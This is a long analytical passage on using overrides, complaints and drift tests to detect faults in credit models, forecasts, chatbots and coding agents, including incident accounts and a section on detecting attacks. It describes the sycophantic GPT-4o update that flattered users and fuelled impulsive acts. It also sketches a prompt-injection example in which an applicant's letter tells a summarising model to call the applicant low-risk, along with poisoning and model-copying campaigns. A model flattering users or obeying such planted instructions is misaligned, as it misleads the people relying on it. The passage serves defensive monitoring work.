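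The court's rota assigned judges to cases almost at random, so the judges received similar groups of defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given risk score, and their records show roughly how that whole group behaves when free. The researchers extended the trend across judges to a release rate of 100% to estimate what would have happened if the algorithm had made the decisions. They then compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that a lenient judge would not look unskilled just for releasing more people.

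On average, the judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. An estimated 69% of judges (standard error 14 points) did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random. Misconduct was 15.9% among the defendants judges released, compared with an estimated 14.7% if they had released everybody, so the people they detained were, if anything, less risky than the people they released.

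The 10% of judges who beat the algorithm overrode it about as often as the others, and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics, so a court could not have identified them by their override rates. Outcomes can identify skilled users, however, because skill was fairly stable. Estimates from the first half of each judge's cases predicted performance in the second half, with a correlation of 0.64 after adjusting for noise.

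Forecasts are easier to check, because a company learns its actual sales within weeks or months whether or not anyone changed the forecast. *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007) covers more than 60,000 forecasts from four British-based companies: a food company, a drug company, a maker of cleaning products and a retailer. Staff adjusted 75% of the software's forecasts on average, and 91% at the food company. At the three companies other than the retailer, the adjustments reduced the average percentage error by 3.6 points.

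That modest gain is the net effect of helpful and harmful adjustments. Large adjustments tended to help, probably because staff made them only when they had solid information, while small ones achieved little. Reductions worked much better than increases, and more than a third of the increases were in the wrong direction. Fildes and Goodwin calculate that the three companies would have cut their average error by more than 20 points if they had allowed only reductions.

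Newer work suggests that the overall benefit is small. *Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) reanalysed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that adjustments typically improved accuracy for just over half of the products. Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Imdahl examined 30 million forecasts that an AI system made for a large European grocer. *Trust the machine! Enhancing the cooperation of humans and AI*, a summary by KLU, the university where two of them work, reports that planners changed about 5% of the forecasts and that only half of the changes improved accuracy. The grocer's planners overrode a far smaller share of forecasts than the 75% in the older study, but their overrides were no more reliable.

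### Why the records disagree

One reason is private information, meaning facts the user has and the model lacks. At the grocer, planners who knew about a local event or a competitor's plans improved more than 70% of the forecasts they changed, compared with half overall. The skilled and less skilled bail judges used the algorithm's inputs in much the same way, so they seem to differ in how they used other information. The less skilled judges released fewer defendants who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although neither fact is a strong predictor of misconduct.

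The extra information people use can also be irrelevant. Angelova and colleagues studied judges who had handled the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release. Such a case should not affect decisions about unrelated defendants, but over the next four shifts the less skilled judges' release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points, while the skilled judges' rate barely changed. In the six forecasting studies, Fildes and colleagues found only weak evidence that staff made good use of information the software lacked. Staff seemed to respond to irrelevant cues instead.

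Incentives can suppress overrides. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses a risk tool to help officers decide whether to detain people while their immigration cases are pending. On 5 June 2017, ICE removed the tool's ability to recommend release, and the tool then recommended detention in more than nine out of ten cases. *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025) found that releases fell from around 10% of decisions to around 5%. Officers overrode recommendations to detain only slightly more often than before, and supervisors became more likely to reverse those overrides.

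ICE made this change on purpose, but an accidental fault with the same effect would have changed the override rate just as little. A chart of the tool's outputs would have shown it at once. Before the change, Hausman notes, officers had overridden well over half of the tool's recommendations to release, so they were not generally deferential. They readily overrode the tool to detain someone but almost never to release someone.

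Written reasons do not necessarily make such overrides easier to interpret. According to HSToday, a government audit found that ICE released 3% of the 339,478 people whom the tool recommended detaining in fiscal years 2022 and 2023. In a sample of 266 of these releases, 71% lacked a sufficient justification in the file. Without one, an auditor cannot tell whether the override was good or bad.

Judges respond to incentives as well. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct hardly changed. The wording on the screen can also change decisions. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared bail cases with and without a recommendation.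 A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases, perhaps because a judge who follows official advice risks less blame. McKay (2025) points out in *Who decides* that the recommendations changed decisions even when the algorithm's predictions stayed the same. The lender could therefore change its override rate by adding the word "approve" next to a score.

Users may also be aiming for something other than what the model predicts. At the retailer in Fildes and Goodwin's study, upward adjustments more than doubled the average error, from 32% to 65%. Its staff wanted a figure that sales would rarely exceed, so that the shelves would not run empty, rather than a prediction of the most likely sales. Their overrides were therefore not evidence that either the software or their own judgement of demand was bad. But they had never written this goal down, and colleagues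 who read the numbers as ordinary forecasts could have made poor decisions.

*Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* measured how overrides affected profits in a large field experiment at a chain of spare parts shops. Letting merchants override the forecasts that fed the ordering software raised profits by 4.92% on average, compared with leaving the software alone. The experiment also confirmed that better forecasts do not always mean higher profits, so an analyst who judged the merchants on accuracy alone could have undervalued them.

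This objection is weaker for the studies of bail and hiring. The law allows the judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, and Angelova and colleagues got similar results when they counted only new arrests or weighted each type of misconduct by its social cost. Hoffman and colleagues checked whether managers were choosing productive workers over loyal ones. They found no sign of this in the six firms that supplied data on output per hour, although the estimates were imprecise.

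Selective labels limit some of these studies far more than others. Without the random assignment of judges, Angelova and colleagues could have concluded only that between 0% and 98% of judges did worse than the algorithm, depending on how detained defendants would have behaved if released. Their 90% figure relies on extending the trend to defendants whom few judges released. The hiring study has no outcomes for applicants who never got a job, and the child welfare study has no service decisions for calls that nobody investigated. Forecasters come closest to having complete labels, though a shop that runs out of stock cannot record the sales it would have made. The finding that about half of forecast adjustments help is therefore more reliable than the estimates for judges or managers, but it concerns a task in which mistakes do much less harm.

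### A fault in the model or in the user

Overrides suggest a model error when many users independently correct the same kind of output in the same direction. In Allegheny, workers as a group investigated cases that the tool had underestimated at about twice the rate of others with similar scores. The underestimated cases shared a set of records that the tool had misread. An analyst could look for such a pattern without knowing the correct scores, by listing the recorded facts that distinguish overridden cases from accepted ones with the same score. If previous welfare cases were among those facts, the analyst would then check how the tool read that field.

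The size of users' corrections can be more informative than their number. *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* (McKinley, Brau and colleagues, 2026) reports two laboratory experiments and an analysis of about 575,000 observations from a multinational retailer that was replacing a traditional forecasting model with an AI system. Managers lowered forecasts that were too high and raised those that were too low, and their adjustments shrank as the system improved. This is the best evidence here that users' corrections can track a model's errors over time. However, a company would have to allow for how the system is labelled, because people reacted more strongly to the same poor performance when they believed it came from AI. Adjustments could therefore grow after a system is relaunched as AI, even if its errors did not.

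The user is more likely to be at fault when overrides depend on who is making them instead of on the case, as with the lender's nervous new employee. A user fault is also more likely if refusals rise for a few days after a large fraud makes the news, as they did among less skilled bail judges after a shocking case. Corrections that nearly always go one way may also reflect the user's optimism or fear of blame, but a biased model would produce the same pattern. Actual results can help tell whether the user or the model is at fault. If sales keep falling short of the raised forecasts but match the original ones, the planners are at fault.

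Some user errors are regular enough to correct. In the six forecasting studies, Fildes and colleagues improved the adjusted forecasts by removing the staff's typical bias. If planners usually raise forecasts by 20% when 10% would be right, a company can halve the increases and still benefit from what the planners know about the coming month.

A model may be working properly even when users are right to override it. If planners are right to raise forecasts for street festivals, the remedy is to give the model a calendar of local events or to keep letting the planners intervene. Retraining on the same inputs would not help.

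Accuracy can also hide a fault that affects one group more than others. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) describes research on the Allegheny tool which found that decisions based on its scores alone would have been racially biased, and that workers reduced the bias by overriding mistaken scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues compared investigation rates before and after the tool's introduction and found only slight changes for Black and white children. The two findings are compatible, because if workers cancel out a model's bias, the final decisions look much as they did before, and the bias can be seen only by comparing the scores with the overrides.

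## Usage logs and incident reports from chatbots, coding tools and agents

A company can eventually compare a sales forecast with actual sales, but it has no such figure for a chatbot's answer or a program written by an AI agent, because many answers or programs could be acceptable. The providers of these products do have very large logs of what people asked for and how they reacted, and some have published accounts of what happened when quality fell.

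Suppose the lender adds a chatbot that answers 10,000 borrower questions a week. The questions are free text, so the lender has no income field to test for drift, and borrowers have no override button.

### Drift in free text

An analyst must first turn each message into numbers. The simplest ones are its length, its language and whether the model used a tool, such as a web search, to answer it. The PSI and KS tests work on these as they do on income. But even language can be hard to measure. In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) studied almost 18,000 sessions in which software developers worked with coding agents, AI systems that edit files and run commands. Their language detector misread prompts that mixed English with code, so they checked 2,000 doubtful cases by hand.

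To track topics, analysts use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They can run an MMD test or a domain classifier on the embeddings, or group them into clusters and track each cluster's share. Baumann and colleagues turned each English prompt into 768 numbers, compressed these to 20, and found 20 clusters, such as work on user interfaces. But 52% of the prompts fitted no cluster, and a chart of cluster shares would not show a new kind of request that began among them. One cluster drew 61% of its prompts from a single project, so a busy month on that project could look like a general trend. The researchers also removed code and left out very short and very long prompts. A drift monitor built the same way would miss users who had started pasting in whole documents.

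A language model can also sort conversations by purpose. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sorted coding sessions this way and compared the results with automatic records. More than 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or modifying code contained code changes.

With agents, much of the model's input doesn't come from users. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) analysed a sample of logs from the coding tool GitHub Copilot for June 2026, covering 13 million sessions and 761 million calls to language models, or about 59 calls per session. Users typed few requests, but each one set off a loop in which the agent called the model, used a tool, and called the model again. If an updated model runs more tests, the inputs to its later calls will drift even though users are asking for the same things. A provider should therefore check users' own messages for drift separately, but these may be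 hard to identify. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) warns that when one agent starts another, the messages it writes can look just like those typed by users.

### A change in requests or a change in the model

The lender decides when to change its credit model, but the chatbot's provider may change the chatbot's model, instructions or servers without telling the lender. If borrowers begin to correct the chatbot more often, they may be asking harder questions or getting worse answers.

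Comparing rates within topics helps separate the two, as comparing override rates within age groups does for loan applications. Rates can differ widely between topics. Developers in the SWE-chat data pushed back on 74% of prompts about user interfaces, compared with about 46% of prompts overall.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 500,000 Claude conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. A model flagged conversations that could lead people to false beliefs, or to judgements and actions at odds with their own values. The flagged share rose over the year. Risky topics had become more common, but the flagged share also rose within those topics, so the mix of topics could not explain the whole increase. Different people may have started rating conversations, or users may have become more willing to discuss personal crises, so the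 increase does not show that the model got worse. The increase was also gradual, whereas a new model alone would probably have caused a sudden jump.

A more direct check is to keep the requests fixed. The lender could save 500 real questions, send them to the chatbot every day, and grade the answers the same way each time. A lasting fall in the average grade would suggest a cause on the provider's side. Potts and Sudhof (2026) did something similar in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*. They sent 2,000 old ChatGPT questions to newer models, which failed much less often. However, saved questions go out of date, and they reveal only the faults they trigger.

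Without such checks, even a large change is hard to interpret. Between the April and September 2026 releases of the SWE-chat data, the share of agents' code that developers kept rose from 44% to 59%. Over the same period, the data grew from 205 projects to 707, and the share of sessions using Anthropic's Claude Code fell from 85% to 69%. The agents may have improved, or the data may have come from different developers using different tools.

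### Corrections, deletions and repeated requests

Most overrides of chatbots and coding agents are implicit, and each kind has explanations that have nothing to do with a wrong output.

| What the user does | What else it may mean |
|---|---|
| Deletes suggested code | The plan changed, or the code was only a draft |
| Repeats or rephrases a request | The first request was unclear |
| Corrects the model | The user has new requirements |
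| Gives a thumbs down | The model rightly refused to help |
| Interrupts an agent | The agent was slow, or had already done enough |
| Leaves | The answer was sufficient |

Baumann and colleagues could measure deletions precisely because their logs linked each line an agent wrote to the code the developer finally saved. Developers kept 59% of the lines and deleted about 30%, and the agent itself rewrote most of the rest. In 92 of 100 deletions that the researchers checked, the code did not reappear in any form. The true share of code kept is probably lower than 59%, because the data come from developers who chose to publish their logs and exclude sessions in which a developer threw everything away.

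The same developers pushed back in 46% of turns, by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure, and interrupted it in another 4.5%. A language model classified the messages and matched human labels on whether a message was pushback in 79 of 100 test cases. The true rate would be about 25% if all 21 mistakes were false alarms, and about 67% if all were misses. The "correction" category also included developers changing the requirements halfway through, which isn't an agent error.

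Work can succeed despite frequent pushback. Another model rated 87.5% of the sessions at 50 or more out of 100 for success, so many developers seem to correct an agent several times before they get a result they accept. Pushback is still somewhat informative about quality. *SWE-Together* (2026) turned logged sessions into repeatable tasks with a simulated user, and agents that performed better drew fewer corrections. The simulated user applied similar standards to every agent, but real users may become stricter or more relaxed as they get used to a tool, which would weaken the relationship between corrections and performance.

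For chatbots, the reported correction rate varies widely between studies. Several have used WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from 2023–2024 with people who received free access to ChatGPT in return for sharing their logs. In *WildReward* (2026), Peng, Qi and colleagues used a model to classify 10,000 follow-up messages and found that 17% were negative, 1% were positive and 82% expressed no opinion. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025), Liu, Zhang and Choi read 34 conversations from the same collection and found feedback in 30 of the second messages. Their sample was small, but the gap probably comes mainly from different definitions, since they counted a rephrased request or a request for missing detail as negative feedback.

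Counting user feedback automatically adds errors. Liu, Zhang and Choi asked GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, to find the feedback in conversations they had labelled by hand. It found 36% of the feedback, and about four in ten of the messages it flagged contained none. A newer model might do better, but switching to one would make a provider's measured correction rate jump even if the chatbot had not changed.

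Users also don't object to most failures. Potts and Sudhof had Claude Opus 4.6 assess 100,000 WildChat conversations. It found a failure in 63% of them, and in 79% of those the user gave no sign that anything was wrong. In the override formula, h was therefore at most about 21%. In many of these conversations the user wrote only one message, so had no later turn to object in. Among longer conversations, the share of failures without a sign fell to 50%. These figures depend on a model's judgement of what counts as a failure, which the researchers compared with another model's judgement rather than with a large set of human labels. Their test of newer models contained no replies from users, so their finding that most of those models' failures remain invisible was almost guaranteed.

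Users sometimes praise a chatbot for a bad answer or complain about a good one. Liu, Zhang and Choi found that the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, and that users tended to praise a chatbot for complying with requests it should have refused. Peng and colleagues found users complaining about correct refusals. Such cases are too rare to change an overall complaint rate much, but they can do serious damage if developers train a model on the feedback. Peng and colleagues corrected 572 complaints about correct refusals in a dataset of 186,000 reactions, then trained a model to predict which answers people would approve of. The model ranked a correct refusal above the alternative in 90% of test cases, compared with 29% when trained without the corrections.

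### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI had trained the updated model partly on users' ratings. The model was sycophantic, flattering people, endorsing their doubts, fuelling their anger and encouraging impulsive acts.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including a new training reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. Before the release, the new version did well in the company's standard evaluations and in an A/B test, which gave it to a small number of users and compared their ratings and usage with those of other users. Some expert testers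 said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions than to the testers' concerns and released the update.

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. Staff watched early usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see that the model was misbehaving. They changed its standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours and completed the reversal about five days after the release began. OpenAI has not published the ratings from before and after the release, so outsiders can't tell whether they fell.

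The A/B test was weak evidence because ratings were part of both the model's training and its evaluation. A model trained to earn approval should do well on a test of approval, whether or not its answers are better. The lender would make the same mistake if it trained its credit model to avoid overrides and then cited a lower override rate as proof of accuracy.

Ratings can rise while quality falls because people rate what they can see at the time. In Sharma and colleagues' data, conversations with the potential to mislead users received more thumbs up than average, as did those in which the user had evidently adopted a false belief. Ratings were well below average when users showed signs of regret after acting on the model's words, for example by sending a message it had drafted. Approval seems to fall only once people recognise the harm. Because users rated whole conversations, we can't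 tell from the study whether they approved of the harmful part.

A change in who responds can have the same effect. If 80 of 100 borrowers who rate the chatbot are satisfied, and half of the other 20 give up on it, approval rises from 80% to 89% although no answer has improved. (Attackers can also submit false ratings.)

The share of an agent's code that developers keep can be misleading in a similar way. In the SWE-chat data, developers kept 65% of the agent's lines when agents wrote at least 99% of the saved code, a practice called vibe coding, and 56% when developers wrote more of the code themselves. But the vibe-coded work introduced 0.47 security weaknesses per 1,000 lines, about three times the rate of the work that developers and agents shared. Part of that gap may come from the kinds of project involved, and a third of all the weaknesses found were of a single type. Even so, a provider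 that tracked only the share of code kept would have ranked the less secure work higher.

### Complaints about Claude

Anthropic has published two accounts of periods when Claude's answers got worse, and in both periods users complained before the company's evaluations revealed a problem. *A postmortem of three recent issues* covers August and September 2025, and *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* covers March and April 2026. The table lists five of the six changes involved.

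| What changed | Start | Fixed or reversed | What evaluations showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 4 September | Missed the problem |
| A settings error put stray characters in answers | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | Missed the problem |
| Claude Code spent less effort on reasoning by default | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | Slightly lower intelligence, which Anthropic accepted in return for speed |
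| A bug kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | Did not reproduce the problem at first |
| New instructions limited the length of answers | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | No problem before release; a broader set later showed a 3% drop |

The sixth change, in August 2025, exposed a fault in a compiler, the software that translates code into instructions for the chips. The fault sometimes caused the system to ignore the most likely next word.

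The misdirected requests show why early complaints are hard to interpret. At first the error affected only 0.8% of requests to the model Claude Sonnet 4. Suppose users complain about 5% of normal answers and 15% of degraded ones. The overall complaint rate would rise from 5% to 5.08%, too little to notice among 10,000 answers a day. On 29 August an unrelated change to how Anthropic spread requests across its servers made the error much more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests. The complaint rate in this example would then be 6.6%, enough to trigger an alarm on a control chart. If the provider recorded which server produced each answer, it could detect the problem much sooner, because the 80 degraded answers a day would draw about 12 complaints instead of the 4 expected from normal answers.

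Complaints jumped on 29 August, but Anthropic's staff did not connect them with a change that seemed routine. Several faults were causing different symptoms for different users, and some users noticed nothing. The evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. A drift test on users' requests could not have helped, since the requests had not changed. Checks on the outputs could have caught some cases, such as Thai characters in an answer to an English question, and Anthropic has since added such a check. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), its public log of the incident, records it as resolved on 17 September, six weeks after the first fault began.

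In 2026 users again noticed problems before tests revealed them. Anthropic began investigating their reports in early March but found them hard to distinguish from normal variation. It restored the higher reasoning effort after 34 days because users objected to the change. The bug that deleted Claude's reasoning had passed code reviews, automated tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce inside the company. Users described Claude as forgetful and repetitive. Some also reported reaching their usage limits sooner, which Anthropic believes was another effect of the bug. By contrast, a broader set of evaluations revealed the problem with the instruction to write shorter answers, and Anthropic reversed that change within four days.

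These accounts make complaints look more reliable than they may be, because a company is less likely to write a detailed report about complaints that led nowhere. OpenAI's findings were less conclusive when it investigated complaints that its coding agent, Codex, was steadily getting worse. Tibo (2025), in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, reports that the team found a mixture of smaller faults and changes in behaviour over time, but no single large fault. In January 2026, the developer johnzfitch reported in *Ghost in the Codex Machine* that he had traced one problem to a security change released on 1 October 2025, a month before OpenAI published its findings.

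### Interruptions of agents: trust or inattention

Users watching an agent work can stop it before it finishes, so interruptions are one of the fastest signs of trouble. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how users' oversight changes with experience, using logs from Claude Code users who signed up after 19 September 2025. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without asking permission in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, they did so in more than 40%. Yet interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among people with about ten sessions to around 9% among more experienced users.

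Anthropic's explanation is that newcomers approve each action in advance and so have little need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks. Either way, the overall interruption rate depends on who is using the product, just as the lender's override rate depends on which underwriters are working. A surge of new customers would therefore lower the interruption rate.

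Anthropic also had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. Users supplied a correction or missing technical context in only 32% of them. In 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone. Slower servers could therefore raise the interruption rate even if the quality of the agent's work stayed the same.

The interruption rate also depends on whether it is measured per turn or per action, and turns can get longer over time. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest turns (the top 0.1%) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. If users interrupt 5% of turns and an agent takes 10 actions per turn, there is one interruption for every 200 actions. If the agent takes 40 actions per turn, there is one for every 800, even though the rate per turn is still 5%.

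Users may interrupt a model less often because it has improved or because they have stopped paying attention. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The higher success rate makes the drop in interventions reassuring, although Claude itself judged which tasks had succeeded. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which users who must approve one action after another stop looking closely at what they approve. This resembles the automation bias that experiments have found in clinicians. People also appear to supervise agents less on complex tasks, which are harder to supervise. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents that Anthropic's customers had built, people had some involvement in 87% of the simplest tasks and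 67% of the most complex. Both figures are upper limits, because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none.

The timing of interruptions gives some evidence of whether users are paying attention. In 14.7% of interrupted turns in the SWE-chat data, the user stopped the agent just as it had finished a plan and was about to carry it out, a step that accounts for only 0.1% of agents' actions. Those users were evidently reading the plans. Recording when people intervene is therefore more useful than only counting interventions, but it cannot show what they overlooked.

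Users may interrupt an agent less often because they have learned to trust its good work or because they have become careless. Suppose the agent goes wrong in 5% of turns, and users interrupt 60% of those turns and 4% of the others, for an overall rate of 6.8%. The rate falls to 4.9% if trust leads them to interrupt only 2% of the turns that are going well, or if carelessness leads them to interrupt only 22% of the turns that are going wrong. Mistakes that nobody stops still make up 2% of all turns in the first case, but rise to 3.9% in the second. To find out which has happened, the provider has to check a random sample of the turns that users allowed to finish.

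## Security evidence: can these signals reveal an attack?

Most people who interrupt an agent or complain about a chatbot want a better result, but an attacker may want a harmful one and would have little reason to override it. Overrides can therefore reveal an attack only if the output reaches someone who objects to it. Drift tests can reveal an attack only if the attack changes the inputs enough for the tests to detect.

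### Four kinds of attack

Poisoning is the deliberate corruption of data or feedback from which a model learns. If attackers poison the training data before release, drift tests are unlikely to reveal it, because they usually compare new data with the training data. It is more useful to check that nobody has altered the training data. *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with the FBI and other agencies in the US, Australia, New Zealand and the UK, recommends attaching a cryptographic hash to each item. A hash is a short code computed from the data that changes if the data change. It cannot show that the data were sound when it was computed. According to the guidance, attackers could spend as little as $60 to $1,000 to gain enough control over some public web datasets to poison them.

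A crafted input is one designed to make the model err. An example is the single large deposit that the loan brokers coach clients to make. These deposits may cause drift in one field, and an underwriter who reads the bank statement may become suspicious.

In model copying, someone sends a model huge numbers of requests and trains another model on the answers. Developers call this distillation, and it is legitimate when they use it on their own models. Each request may look ordinary even though the total volume is unusual. The copier wants the answers, so they have no reason to override good ones.

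Hidden instructions, also called prompt injection, are commands placed in a document or web page that a language model will read. Suppose the lender uses a language model to summarise the letters that applicants attach, and one letter contains text telling the model to describe the applicant as low-risk. One altered letter hardly changes the distribution of inputs. An underwriter might notice that the summary doesn't match the letter, but only if she opens it.

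| Attack | Do the inputs shift? | Does anyone have reason to override? |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training data | No, if the poisoned data are also the reference | Yes, if users can recognise the resulting errors |
| Poisoned feedback | The feedback shifts, but the model's inputs may not | Attackers submit false overrides; honest users may object later |
| Crafted inputs | Slightly, in the fields the attacker changes | Yes, unless the attacker is the user |
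| Model copying | Volume and repetition rise within some accounts | No |
| Hidden instructions | Hardly at all | Yes, if the user notices the manipulation |

Whether overrides can reveal an attack depends mainly on whether the user is the attacker or the victim. An attacker who gets the harmful output he wants accepts it, so no override appears. A victim may reject the output or complain, which can be the first evidence of an attack. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes separate measures for the two cases. The company can disable a tool for accounts that show signs of misuse, and it has protections for users against prompt injection.

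Victims' objections sometimes reach only the attacker. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese app studio that used Claude to run fake profiles on more than 20 dating apps. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 of them talked to at least 25,000 people. The studio's instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary role-playing app, and no single exchange revealed the fraud. The studio's software recorded which victims had begun to suspect that they were talking to a bot, but this information was not meant for Anthropic, and the studio, as Anthropic's customer, had no reason to complain.

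Even victims who can complain to the provider often won't. People didn't complain about most of the chatbot failures that Potts and Sudhof found, and if they react the same way to hidden instructions, most successful attacks will produce no complaint.

### Fifty hostile applications among 10,000

Suppose attackers submit 50 of the lender's 10,000 weekly applications, and the model wrongly recommends approving all of them. Those 50 are 0.5% of the cases, so they can move any cumulative share, and therefore the KS statistic, by at most 0.005. This is well below the 0.019 threshold for samples of this size. To move the statistic by 0.019, the attackers would need to submit about 190 applications, all above or all below some value.

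The override rate hardly changes either. If underwriters override 60% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones, 50 extra errors add 25 overrides. The rate rises from 12.5% to 12.75% and stays within its control limits of 11.5% and 13.5%. About 200 extra errors a week would push it to the upper limit.

The financial harm could still be large. Underwriters would refuse 30 of the 50 applicants and approve 20. If those 20 each borrow $10,000 and repay nothing, the lender loses $200,000 a week. With the settings used earlier, a CUSUM chart, which adds up small deviations, would take about 17 weeks on average to detect the higher override rate. By then the lender would have lost about $3.4 million.

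These figures hold only if underwriters recognise hostile applications as easily as other errors. If the applications look sound and underwriters override only 10% of the recommendations to approve them, 45 loans go through each week and the override rate doesn't change.

The same 50 applications are much easier to detect if the lender groups its data by source or time. The table compares four ways of looking at them, assuming the lender normally receives about 1,430 applications a day, or 60 an hour.

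| Applications tested | Hostile share | Largest possible KS shift | KS threshold | Override rate | Upper control limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole week | 0.5% | 0.005 | 0.019 | 12.75% | 13.5% |
| One day that includes all 50 | 3.5% | 0.035 | 0.038 | 14.2% | 15.1% |
| One hour with 60 ordinary ones and all 50 | 45% | 0.45 | 0.13 | 34% | 22% |
| 100 from one broker, including all 50 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.14 | 36% | 22% |

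Daily monitoring would still miss the attack, but hourly or broker-level monitoring could catch it. The threshold rises as groups get smaller, but the hostile share rises much faster. If the lender tests 100 brokers every week, the Bonferroni correction raises each broker's KS threshold from 0.14 to about 0.20, which the attack could still exceed.

A broker who specialises in self-employed customers will always differ from the average, so the lender should compare each broker with that broker's own past applications. The lender also needs more than one way to group applications. If the hostile ones come through 50 different brokers, a shared bank account or device may be the only link between them.

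When the price of bitcoin rose sharply in 2017, people tried to mine cryptocurrency on Google's cloud computing service without paying, using stolen credit cards, hijacked accounts and other means. According to *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018), Google had not anticipated this kind of abuse, but its anomaly detector caught it. The detector compared each machine's behaviour over time, and a rented machine's use of computing resources changed drastically when mining began.

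Despite this success, attackers who know what an organisation monitors can often avoid detection. Bursztein therefore recommends giving people who probe a system as little information as possible, delaying that information, and combining several kinds of detector. Published thresholds, such as the customary PSI cut-offs, may help auditors but also help attackers.

### How AI companies detected model copying

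The best-documented cases of usage patterns revealing an attack involve model copying. Bloomberg Government's *Microsoft Probing If DeepSeek-Linked Group Took OpenAI Data* (2025) reports that in autumn 2024 Microsoft's security researchers saw people extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's API, the interface that lets other software use its models. The researchers believed these people might be linked to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. Microsoft and OpenAI then blocked the suspicious accounts, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI say they blocked suspicious accounts possibly linked to Deepseek*.

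Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to copy the reasoning ability of Google's Gemini model in languages other than English. Google's systems detected the campaign as it happened. According to the report, this kind of copying doesn't usually put average users at risk, so they would usually have no reason to complain.

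Anthropic's first detailed account, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), shows why grouping accounts matters. It attributes more than 16 million exchanges to three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of about 670 exchanges per account. One typical prompt was simply a request for Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with data. Hundreds of coordinated accounts sent variations of it tens of thousands of times, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

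The accounts were identifiable partly by what they had in common. Those that Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Moonshot's campaign was harder to recognise because it used several types of account. One network of resellers ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed requests intended to copy the model with requests from unrelated customers. This diluted the pattern, much as the lender's ordinary applications dilute the hostile ones.

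The campaigns later grew. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic attributes 151 million exchanges between May and July to the Chinese company Alibaba, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account. Each request in Alibaba's copying system contained the same fixed prompt, which a provider can look for. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another. Anthropic therefore tries to link suspicious accounts to an organisation and act against all of them together.

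A second Moonshot case in the same report would be especially hard to detect with a drift test on the text of requests. Anthropic found that Moonshot had been forwarding its own customers' questions to Claude and presenting the answers as coming from its Kimi model. Moonshot also saved at least some of the exchanges for training. Over ten days it sent almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts, or about six per account per day. Because the requests came from real users, their content and the volume per account may not have looked unusual. Customers who disliked an answer would have complained to Moonshot rather than to Anthropic.

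Grouping within one company may also be too narrow. In a 2026 advisory on model copying by Chinese companies, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA warn that copiers spread their requests across several providers to avoid detection at any one of them. The agencies recommend that providers combine their records and look for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, individual accounts with the traffic of a large company, and unusual ratios of usage to subscriptions.

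The advisory also recommends subtly altering the answers given to suspected copiers so that those answers are less useful for training. If a provider wrongly suspects an honest customer, that customer may get worse answers without knowing why. Complaints would be useful as evidence of the detector's false alarms. The provider should compare complaint rates between accounts that received altered answers and similar accounts that did not.

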